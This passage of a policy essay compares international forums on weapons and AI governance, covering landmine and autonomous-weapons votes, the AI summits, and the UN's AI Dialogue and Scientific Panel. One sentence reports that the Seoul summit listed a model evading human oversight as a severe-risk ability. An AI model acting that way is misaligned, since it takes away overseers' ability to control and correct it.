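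The restraint did not last. President Trump loosened the policy in 2020 and President Biden restored it in 2022, but in November 2024 Biden agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. India and Pakistan laid mines along much of their border during their 2001–2002 crisis, and Russia has laid them on a vast scale in Ukraine since 2022. According to *Landmine Monitor*, yearly casualties from mines and other explosive remnants of war fell to about 3,500 in 2013 but had risen above 5,700 by 2023.

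American policy on cluster munitions followed the same pattern. Three weeks after negotiators in Dublin adopted the treaty, the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, ordered that from the end of 2018 American forces could use only models that left less than 1 per cent of their bombs unexploded. Officials must have begun work on the order before Dublin, but they knew the treaty was coming. Textron, the last American manufacturer, said in 2016 that it would stop making the weapon because orders had fallen and foreign sales were politically difficult. The Pentagon dropped the deadline in 2017, and from July 2023 the United States sent Ukraine cluster shells from its old stocks.

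Members have also left. Lithuania withdrew from the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then gave notice that they were leaving the mine ban treaty, and all five had left by February 2026. Ukraine, which may not withdraw during a war, told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. The General Assembly backed the mine ban in December 2025 by 159 votes to 1, with Russia against and 19 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* lists all five departing countries among the speakers who explained their positions.

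The five had been members for between 12 and 22 years, and Finland had destroyed more than a million mines. Two decades of meetings, reports and shared clearance work did not keep them in once they feared a Russian invasion. Finland and Poland were the last of the five to join, in 2012, which suggests they were never as sure as the founders. But Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed, as did about 160 others. Members still meet to press for more signatures. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) lists a meeting on cluster munitions in autumn 2026 in Laos, one of the countries worst affected by them.

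### Treaties without the great powers

In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower asked whether a treaty that the strongest states reject can still change what they do. He studied the mine ban and the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, and compared how members and non-members behaved over time. He also examined how non-members justified themselves, because a government that denies having laid mines, or insists that it used them responsibly, has accepted that others may hold it to a standard. He argued that the mine ban could influence non-members because it rested on older rules they already accepted, such as the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

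Bower found real but partial effects, strongest for mines. The Bush administration withdrew the American signature from the International Criminal Court's treaty in 2002 and pressed about a hundred governments to promise never to hand Americans over to the court. Yet in 2005 it let the Security Council refer the killings in Darfur to the court, and in 2011 the Obama administration voted to refer Libya. Those decisions are hard to explain if the treaty had no influence, but Washington gave up very little by them because the suspects were its opponents. The United States imposed sanctions on court officials in 2020 and again in 2025, after the court investigated Americans and Israelis.

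By Checkel's standard for process tracing, the main rival explanation for states giving up mines is that armies no longer wanted them. An army that fights abroad with aircraft and precision weapons has little use for a minefield, and it may have to cross its own. This explains the United States' long abstention from using mines nearly as well as the treaty does. It also predicts what happened next. Demand returned when Russia showed that minefields could stop an armoured offensive, and the countries that left the treaty were those nearest to Russia. But declining usefulness doesn't explain why an American delegation travelled to Mozambique to make promises to members of a treaty that the United States had refused to sign. The treaty seems to have discouraged the use of a weapon that was already becoming less useful.

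The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons tests the approach on a weapon that its owners value highly. The General Assembly started the talks by majority vote, although the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voted against, and the negotiators finished in July 2017, less than four months after their first session. By October 2025, 95 states had signed and 74 had become full members. None of these states has nuclear weapons, and none of the nine countries that have them has changed its policy because of the treaty. In the invented example's terms, the members account for none of the activity, so the depth of their commitments has no effect unless outsiders imitate them.

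### Twelve years on autonomous weapons

The CCW's members have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, since May 2014. Formal expert meetings began in 2017, and in 2019 the members endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a ban, blames the consensus rule and lists India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the main states that used it to prevent treaty negotiations. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan was also among those blocking progress at the December 2021 review conference.

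Frustrated supporters took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. The roll calls on the Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) show how individual governments voted, and the UN's account of the December 2025 session names the governments for that year. For 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the total in favour.

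| Year | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4: Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | 11: China, Iran, Israel, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| 2024 | 166 | 3: Belarus, North Korea, Russia | 15: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine; Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Türkiye; China, Fiji, India and Nicaragua |
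| 2025 | 164 | 6: Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 7: Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |
| 2026 | 163 | – | – |

Yes votes rose from 152 in 2023 to 166 the next year, which campaigners called a record, because more states turned up. Twenty-six states missed the 2023 vote, held three days before Christmas, and 17 of them voted yes the next year. Among the states that voted both times, four moved to yes (Madagascar, Mali, Niger and the United Arab Emirates) and seven moved from yes to abstention (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania and Ukraine), which gives 152 + 17 + 4 − 7 = 166.

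The Assembly's disarmament committee also votes on each resolution before the full Assembly does, and attendance there is steadier. The committee vote in 2023 was 164 to 5 with 8 abstentions, according to a United Nations summary. In 2024 it was 161 to 3 with 13 abstentions, and in 2025 it was 156 to 5 with 8. Counting abstentions, the share in favour was 93, 91 and 92 per cent, so it barely changed over three years of resolutions and consultations.

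Six of the seven states that retreated in 2024 are in eastern Europe, and they include four of the five that left the mine ban the following year. The war in Ukraine, where both sides depend on drones and jamming cuts the link to the pilot, explains their votes much better than anything delegates heard at the talks. By 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and Ukraine were no longer among the abstainers, so they had either voted yes again or not voted.

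Four governments hardened their positions in 2025. Israel went from abstaining to voting no, Burundi and the United States went from yes to no, and Argentina went from yes to abstaining. The American change was the most important, although it was smaller than it looks. Human Rights Watch reports that in 2024, when the United States voted yes, it also vigorously opposed any mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the resolution therefore offered only informal consultations. In 2025 the Trump administration would not support even that limited text. It also reversed the American vote on a companion resolution about military AI, which it called a step on the "unwelcome and unhelpful path" to global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

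A wide forum can produce a text that governments reject even when they agree with its central point. In another vote that year, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including any that use AI. The United States, Britain and France voted against the resolution, although all three had already committed themselves to human control of nuclear decisions, and the United States had affirmed it jointly with China in Lima. The resolution covered more systems than the Lima sentence did, and it presented human control as a stopgap until nuclear weapons are abolished, which none of the three wanted to endorse.

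### The review conference of November 2026

On 4 September 2026 the expert group at the Geneva talks adopted by consensus a set of elements for an "instrument", without saying whether the instrument would be binding, according to a United Nations transcript of later remarks by its Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining the weapons. Since the group works by consensus, none of Russia, the United States, India or Israel had blocked the definition. The group took more than twelve years to get that far, compared with about five for the American and Chinese specialists who defined the basic terms of nuclear strategy and of military AI.

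The CCW's review conference then met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Halfway through the meeting, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Opposition from the United States and Russia prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war were enough, citing a paper it had submitted in 2024. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* also lists Israel among the opponents.

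The members compromised on 21 November. The expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only at the end whether it binds anyone. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate, and Stop Killer Robots called it diluted. Both descriptions are fair. Drafting an instrument is progress, because in 2021 the conference could not agree to work on any. But the group cannot finish without the consent of the three governments that object most, and they have conceded nothing about the result.

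### Did the talks move anyone?

Russia, the United States and Israel still block agreement on autonomous weapons after twelve years of meetings, which suggests that the meetings have not softened their positions. The United States and Israel took a harder line in New York in 2025 than in 2024, and Russia's vote has not changed since 2023. China has abstained in every vote. In Geneva it has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that few planned systems would qualify.

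India is the most likely exception. It voted against the resolution in 2023 and abstained in 2024. In 2025 it was not listed among the votes against or the abstentions, and it gave the committee an explanation of its vote, so it probably voted yes. Reports of the 2026 conference do not mention it among the main opponents. But the resolutions had also changed. India had long insisted that the subject belonged in Geneva, under consensus, where it has a veto. According to the United Nations record, one delegation objected to the 2023 draft on much the same grounds and complained that it dwelt too much on risks. The 2024 resolution opened new consultations in New York. The 2025 resolution urged the CCW's members to complete their own set of elements with a view to future negotiations. India could support that without giving up its veto, so the resolutions may have changed more than India's position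 did.

Türkiye, which abstained in all three years, praised the elements in 2026 as a "significant achievement" and a solid basis for later work, according to a UN transcript. This is warmer than abstention, and continued contact may well have helped. But Türkiye exports armed drones, and the document does not commit it to anything. Japan, a blocker in 2021, has since voted for the resolutions, but votes for consultations do not show whether it would accept a treaty.

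The talks have had more visible effects on states that were already sympathetic. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported that 42 of them were ready by September 2025 to start negotiating on the group's draft, and the 98 supporters of binding rules a year later included governments that had only wanted discussion in 2014. Small countries with few experts on a technical subject can learn about it in a wide forum, which also gives them a draft they could take elsewhere. Supporters of a mine ban likewise met one another during the failing CCW talks.

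Those supporters could now leave, as Canada and Norway did. A majority in the General Assembly could open negotiations, and judging by the earlier treaties a text would take one or two years, about as long as the members have just given the expert group. But the United States, Russia and Israel would stay out, probably with China, and these are among the countries doing most to develop the weapons. Countries outside the mine treaty gave up many of their mines because the mines had lost much of their military value and anyone could photograph the victims. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, are gaining value in a war now under way. A software update can turn a drone that waits for a human's approval into one that doesn't, and an investigator who finds the wreckage may be unable to tell which it was, so shame would work badly against countries that use them.

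A treaty of the willing could still bind the many countries that buy such weapons, and members could refuse to export components or host outsiders' systems. That would be useful if the members included major suppliers. Several major suppliers, including Germany, South Korea and the United Kingdom, voted for consultations, but that vote is a poor guide to who would sign, and Britain has opposed a new treaty for years. Until those governments are asked to choose whether to join, any estimate of the treaty's coverage or leakage is a guess.

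## The forums open to AI safety, compared

Governments have opened one AI forum after another, and most belong to several. No government has yet left one to write a stricter treaty elsewhere, as Canada did over landmines. The table compares seven of these forums as of early December 2026. The start is the month when governments announced the process or, for the Council of Europe, when its drafting committee first met. The next column gives the number of months from then until members first agreed on a text.

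| Forum | Start | Months to first agreed text | Members | US and China both in? | Binding? | How the content changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | April 2022 | 25 | 46 member states, the EU and 11 other states negotiated it | US only | Yes, for states that ratify | Duties for companies became more flexible during drafting |
| G7 Hiroshima process | May 2023 | 5 | Seven countries and the EU | US only | No | A code for developers, then a reporting form; absent from the leaders' 2026 texts |
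| AI summits | June 2023 | 5 | 28 countries and the EU in 2023, about 90 countries in 2026 | Both signed in 2023 and 2026, only one in 2024 and 2025 | No | From catastrophic risk to growth and access |
| US–China channel | November 2023 | 12 | Two | Both | No | From nuclear launch decisions to AI incidents |
| Network of AI safety institutes | May 2024 | 6 | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | US only | No | Dropped "safety" from its name |
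| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | September 2024 | None on substance after 26 | Open to all 193 UN members | Both attend | No | Safety is one of four themes, but not a point of agreement |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2025 | 12 | 38 founding members | China only | A treaty that sets up a body | Help for poorer countries comes first |

Smaller forums do not reliably reach agreement faster. The G7 and the first summit each produced a text in five months, although the summit had more than three times as many signatories. Two governments took a year to agree on one sentence about nuclear weapons. Legal force seems to slow agreement more than size does, since the Council of Europe spent two years on a convention that binds the states that ratify it.

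Those duties are mild in the areas where AI safety advocates would want them strictest. States must assess AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and give people a way to complain if AI harms their rights. To keep the United States and other non-members in the negotiations, the drafters let each state choose whether to apply the rules directly to private companies or deal with companies in some other way. They also exempted national security. The United States signed on the opening day in September 2024, four months before Donald Trump returned to office. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications. It deals more with abuses of rights than with loss of control over a powerful system.

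The newest body is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026), and eight more signed at the end of that month (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). In November China became the first to ratify it (Brasil de Fato, *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial*, 2026). By then the organisation had 38 founding members and was still preparing to operate (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). Any state may join, but no major Western power has.

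### Safety at the summits

Six months after 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further in Seoul. They named abilities that would make a model a severe risk, such as helping somebody to build a biological weapon or evading human oversight, and agreed to work on thresholds for such risks in time for the next summit. China attended but did not sign. The two groups were almost the same size, so group size does not explain the stronger text. China's decision not to sign may partly explain it, though ministers had also had six more months to consider the issue.

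The Paris statement of February 2025, which had about sixty signatories, set no thresholds. It dealt mainly with access, jobs and sustainability, and mentioned safety as one adjective among several. Britain refused to sign partly because the text did too little on national security. A year later in New Delhi, 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed a declaration with no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Late signatories brought the total to 91 countries and organisations, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. Secure and trustworthy AI was one of the declaration's seven themes, but Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported that critics called the text too generic to protect the public.

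The summits thus gave less attention to safety as more countries joined, but their joining may not be the cause. France chose its themes for the Paris summit during 2024, before the newcomers had signed anything, so its own preferences better explain the shift there. The US government changed only three weeks before that summit, too late to have shaped most of the text, and the new administration rejected the text anyway.

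The governments new to the New Delhi summit are a more convincing explanation for its weak text. Before the UN Dialogue, its organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. A summit that admits many more governments will tend to move towards what most governments want, and a government without a large AI industry usually wants access to the technology before limits on it. The weak text also suited the United States, which signed it.

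The summits' most durable products all date from the first two, when fewer than thirty countries signed. Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and Seoul produced the network of safety institutes and the company frameworks. Like the summits, the network has since dropped "safety" from its name. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as China Focus noted. The new name may not change what its scientists test, but governments rarely rename a body without wanting to signal something.

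Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Albert Rösti, the minister who announced the dates, said Switzerland wanted to emphasise participation by developing countries and better links between rule-making, science and practical use (La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, 2026). The government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge, with a budget of nearly six million francs (ICTjournal, *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). Preparatory talks with India in December 2026 covered data governance, sustainable data centres and access to computing power (Free Press Journal, *India & Switzerland Eye Stronger AI Ties, Trustworthy Technology Takes Centre Stage*, 2026). None of these plans makes dangerous capabilities the main focus again.

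### Whether other states moved

Apart from the United States and China, Britain changed its position most visibly. It hosted the Bletchley summit, declined to sign the Paris declaration, and then endorsed the New Delhi declaration along with the rest of the G7, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). The New Delhi text was no stronger on national security than the one Britain had refused. The United States had also refused in Paris and signed in New Delhi, so alignment with an ally is a simpler explanation for Britain's decisions than anything that happened at the meetings. Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

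South Korea is the best candidate for a state that moved towards stricter rules. It signed the Bletchley declaration, co-hosted the next summit in Seoul, and seven months later passed a law that requires developers of models above a computing threshold to identify and reduce risks. This is a domestic rule, the fourth rung on the ladder, and none of the summits required it. But South Korean legislators had been working on AI bills since 2020. The summits may have led them to add the clause on very large models to a law they would have passed anyway, but showing this would require committee papers that trace the clause to one of the summits.

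India announced its own safety institute in January 2025, but that November its government decided that it did not need a separate AI law. This looks like what Johnston calls mimicking.

Some states join any forum open to them. Kazakhstan entered Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals, in June 2026, and signed China's founding agreement three weeks later. Georgia signed both the Council of Europe's convention and the Chinese agreement. Joining required little of these governments, so their membership provides almost no evidence of their views on safety.

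A simpler reason no AI forum has won over a holdout on safety is that, since the Seoul summit, the forums with broad membership have asked for almost nothing a government would mind accepting. The United States is the exception because it objects to international governance itself.

### The case for a forum open to all

Most countries will use AI systems they had no part in building. The best argument for the UN is that it gives those countries a say on formally equal terms. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) makes this case well, but concedes that the breadth that gives the Dialogue its legitimacy also makes it harder to get beyond the lowest common denominator.

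Legitimacy matters in practice because governments will apply a rule more willingly if they helped to write it. A rule such as the audit before market access that the Beijing scientists proposed has more force the more markets apply it. Broad coverage also matters because developers can move training to a country with looser rules, and an incident can start anywhere that people run the models.

Wide forums also include China. It signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, and its ambassador spoke at the UN Dialogue. The G7 and the safety institutes' network left it out, and eight months after the network first met, China proposed its own organisation. Exclusion may not have been the cause, because China had other reasons to want a body based in Shanghai. But participants in a closed discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues worried that Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation would together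 split AI governance into two camps.

Those participants called the Chinese organisation more an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. They may be right, but they also said it had few African members, when by Stan's count ten of the first 29 were African. It is attracting the governments that the Western clubs leave out. It has little safety content so far, although the chair's statement at the conference where China launched it called for stronger safeguards on the most advanced models, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026).

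The UN Dialogue has drawn wide participation but has not yet produced agreement on safety. Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In September its two chairs published a summary in their own names. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that they saw convergence on AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights, the protection of children and the need for cooperation. The shared ground was access to technology, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found that states' statements offered very little on where governments should deal with AI as a danger to peace and security.

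A forum that aims to include everyone now has more trouble with the United States than with China. In August 2025 the United States allowed the resolution creating the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel to pass by consensus. Six months later it demanded a recorded vote on the Panel's members and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side, according to an Associated Press report in The Republic. An adviser from the White House science office spoke for the United States in Geneva.

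### The case for a small group

The strongest case for keeping the group small is that computing power is so concentrated. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to the Scientific Panel's first report, as cited by Tanner and colleagues. The other 191 UN members share the remaining tenth. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore cover about 90 per cent of this computing power. The G7 and the safety institutes' network, which lack China, can cover at most 85 per cent, and the Chinese organisation, which lacks the United States, at most 25 per cent.

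The Panel also reported that the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling in size every four to seven months. The growth over a negotiation that lasts m months is then:

growth = 2^(m / doubling time)

The G7 took five months to produce its code, and at those rates capability would grow by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4 in that time. It would grow by a factor of 24 to 256 in the 32 months between the UN's decision to hold a Dialogue, in September 2024, and the second session in May 2027. A rule that names a particular ability would be out of date long before the UN adopted it. Speed matters less for rules that set a procedure, such as testing before release, because they would last longer.

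Edelman said on the Brookings podcast that if national governments struggle to keep up with AI, international organisations might struggle more. He expected talks between the United States and China to stay at the forefront because those two countries have the most to gain and lose.

In theory, small groups can also demand more of their members, but the like-minded governments in the G7 and Pax Silica have so far chosen not to bind themselves on AI, even though China has no veto in either group. The G7's Hiroshima code is voluntary. In May 2026 G7 officials updated the form on which companies report how they follow it, but the nine declarations that leaders adopted at Évian a month later did not mention the Hiroshima process. The leaders gave more attention to children's safety, supply chains and infrastructure. Pax Silica has 24 signatories, and its June summit produced a joint statement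 in favour of AI-led growth.

The small bodies also depend heavily on the United States. When the American government lost interest in safety, the G7 and the institutes' network were exposed to the change at least as much as the summits were. Scientists from the network's members can still run joint tests on the same models and compare methods, which the UN cannot easily match. Companies are more likely to show an unreleased system to one or two trusted institutes than to a meeting of 163 delegations.

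### Small groups that write for others

A small group can write a rule that others adopt later, which would combine depth with breadth if it worked. In the quickest example for AI, the OECD adopted a set of principles in May 2019, and less than three weeks later the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from them. Governments endorsed qualities such as transparency and accountability, and none had to change a law to comply.

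The OECD's definition of an AI system spread more widely. The OECD revised it in November 2023, and both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention use very similar wording. A definition drafted by a small body now helps to decide which products fall under binding law. But the governments that adopted it already wanted to regulate and needed a definition.

The Hiroshima AI Process took the same approach and achieved less. In May 2024 Japan gathered 49 countries and the EU into a "friends group" to support the process's code of conduct, and about twenty companies filed the first reports in 2025. The countries took on no duties, and most of the companies that reported already published such information.

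Rules on military AI have been weakened or have lost their first backers when more states were brought in. The United States dropped the clause on human control of nuclear weapons from its declaration on military AI before opening the final version to other states in November 2023. In 2025 it voted against the UN General Assembly's broader resolution on the same subject.

The clubs that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described grow only if membership is worth having. An AI club led by the United States would have a great deal to offer. According to Tanner and colleagues, many of Pax Silica's signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models after Washington held up the release of an Anthropic model. India also joined the alliance on the sidelines of the New Delhi summit (Fortune, 2026), so governments do want to be members. But in return Washington has asked for cooperation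 on supply chains, not for safety tests. Until some government makes access conditional on a safety rule, nobody will know whether offering membership benefits can get others to adopt such rules for AI.

### Shared evidence

In the opposite combination, a wide group agrees on the evidence, and smaller groups or single governments write rules from it. The International AI Safety Report is the main attempt at this. Bengio chairs it, about a hundred experts contribute, and thirty countries, including China, nominated advisers, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD. An interim version reached ministers in Seoul, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The report sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and "systemic" harms, such as those to jobs and privacy. It assesses what is known about these risks but makes no policy recommendations, which lets governments that disagree about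 regulation accept it.

California provides the best evidence that this sequence can work. After Governor Newsom vetoed the first safety bill in 2024, he asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report drew on the international one, and the law he signed that September drew on both. Tanner and colleagues trace its incident-reporting rules, which cover four categories of risk, to the two reports. The steps are public and happened in the right order, and they show that shared evidence shaped the content of the law. California might have passed a law anyway, since Newsom, when he vetoed the first bill, promised to try again.

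The evidence from China is weaker. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that the report's three categories appear in Chinese AI law, but the participants were anonymous and Tanner and colleagues name no law. China's official safety framework provides a partial check. The first version, in September 2024, divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use. A second version a year later, eight months after the report's first full edition, added a group for wider effects on society. The new division resembles the report's, and it came late enough for the report to have influenced it. But the 2024 version already covered many of the same social harms under risks from use, so the Chinese drafters could have reached the new division independently.

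If Chinese regulators did borrow the categories, that matters because governments that sort incidents in the same way can compare them. The channel that Trump and Xi approved in September will need such comparisons. New York and California also coordinated their definitions of an AI incident, because reports that follow different methods are hard to add together.

The UN's Scientific Panel does similar work with a broader membership. Its 40 members come from all five UN regions, and they wrote their first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Participants in the closed discussion thought the forums were converging on the same list of risks, partly because of the two reports. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, which makes the overlap less impressive. Like the Safety Report's writers, the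 Panel's chairs refused to recommend policies, saying this would politicise its evidence.

The Panel's report also identified a limit on the whole approach, which is that clear evidence of a danger may come too late to act on. Shared evidence can settle arguments about what AI systems have already done, but governments disagree most about what future systems might do. In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised, some participants thought Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously only once they saw proof of human-level AI, while others thought recent releases had already begun to change policymakers' minds.

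The Panel will submit its next annual report to the Dialogue's second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The General Assembly gave the Panel a three-year mandate but has so far authorised only that one further session of the Dialogue, so the Panel may continue after the Dialogue has ended.
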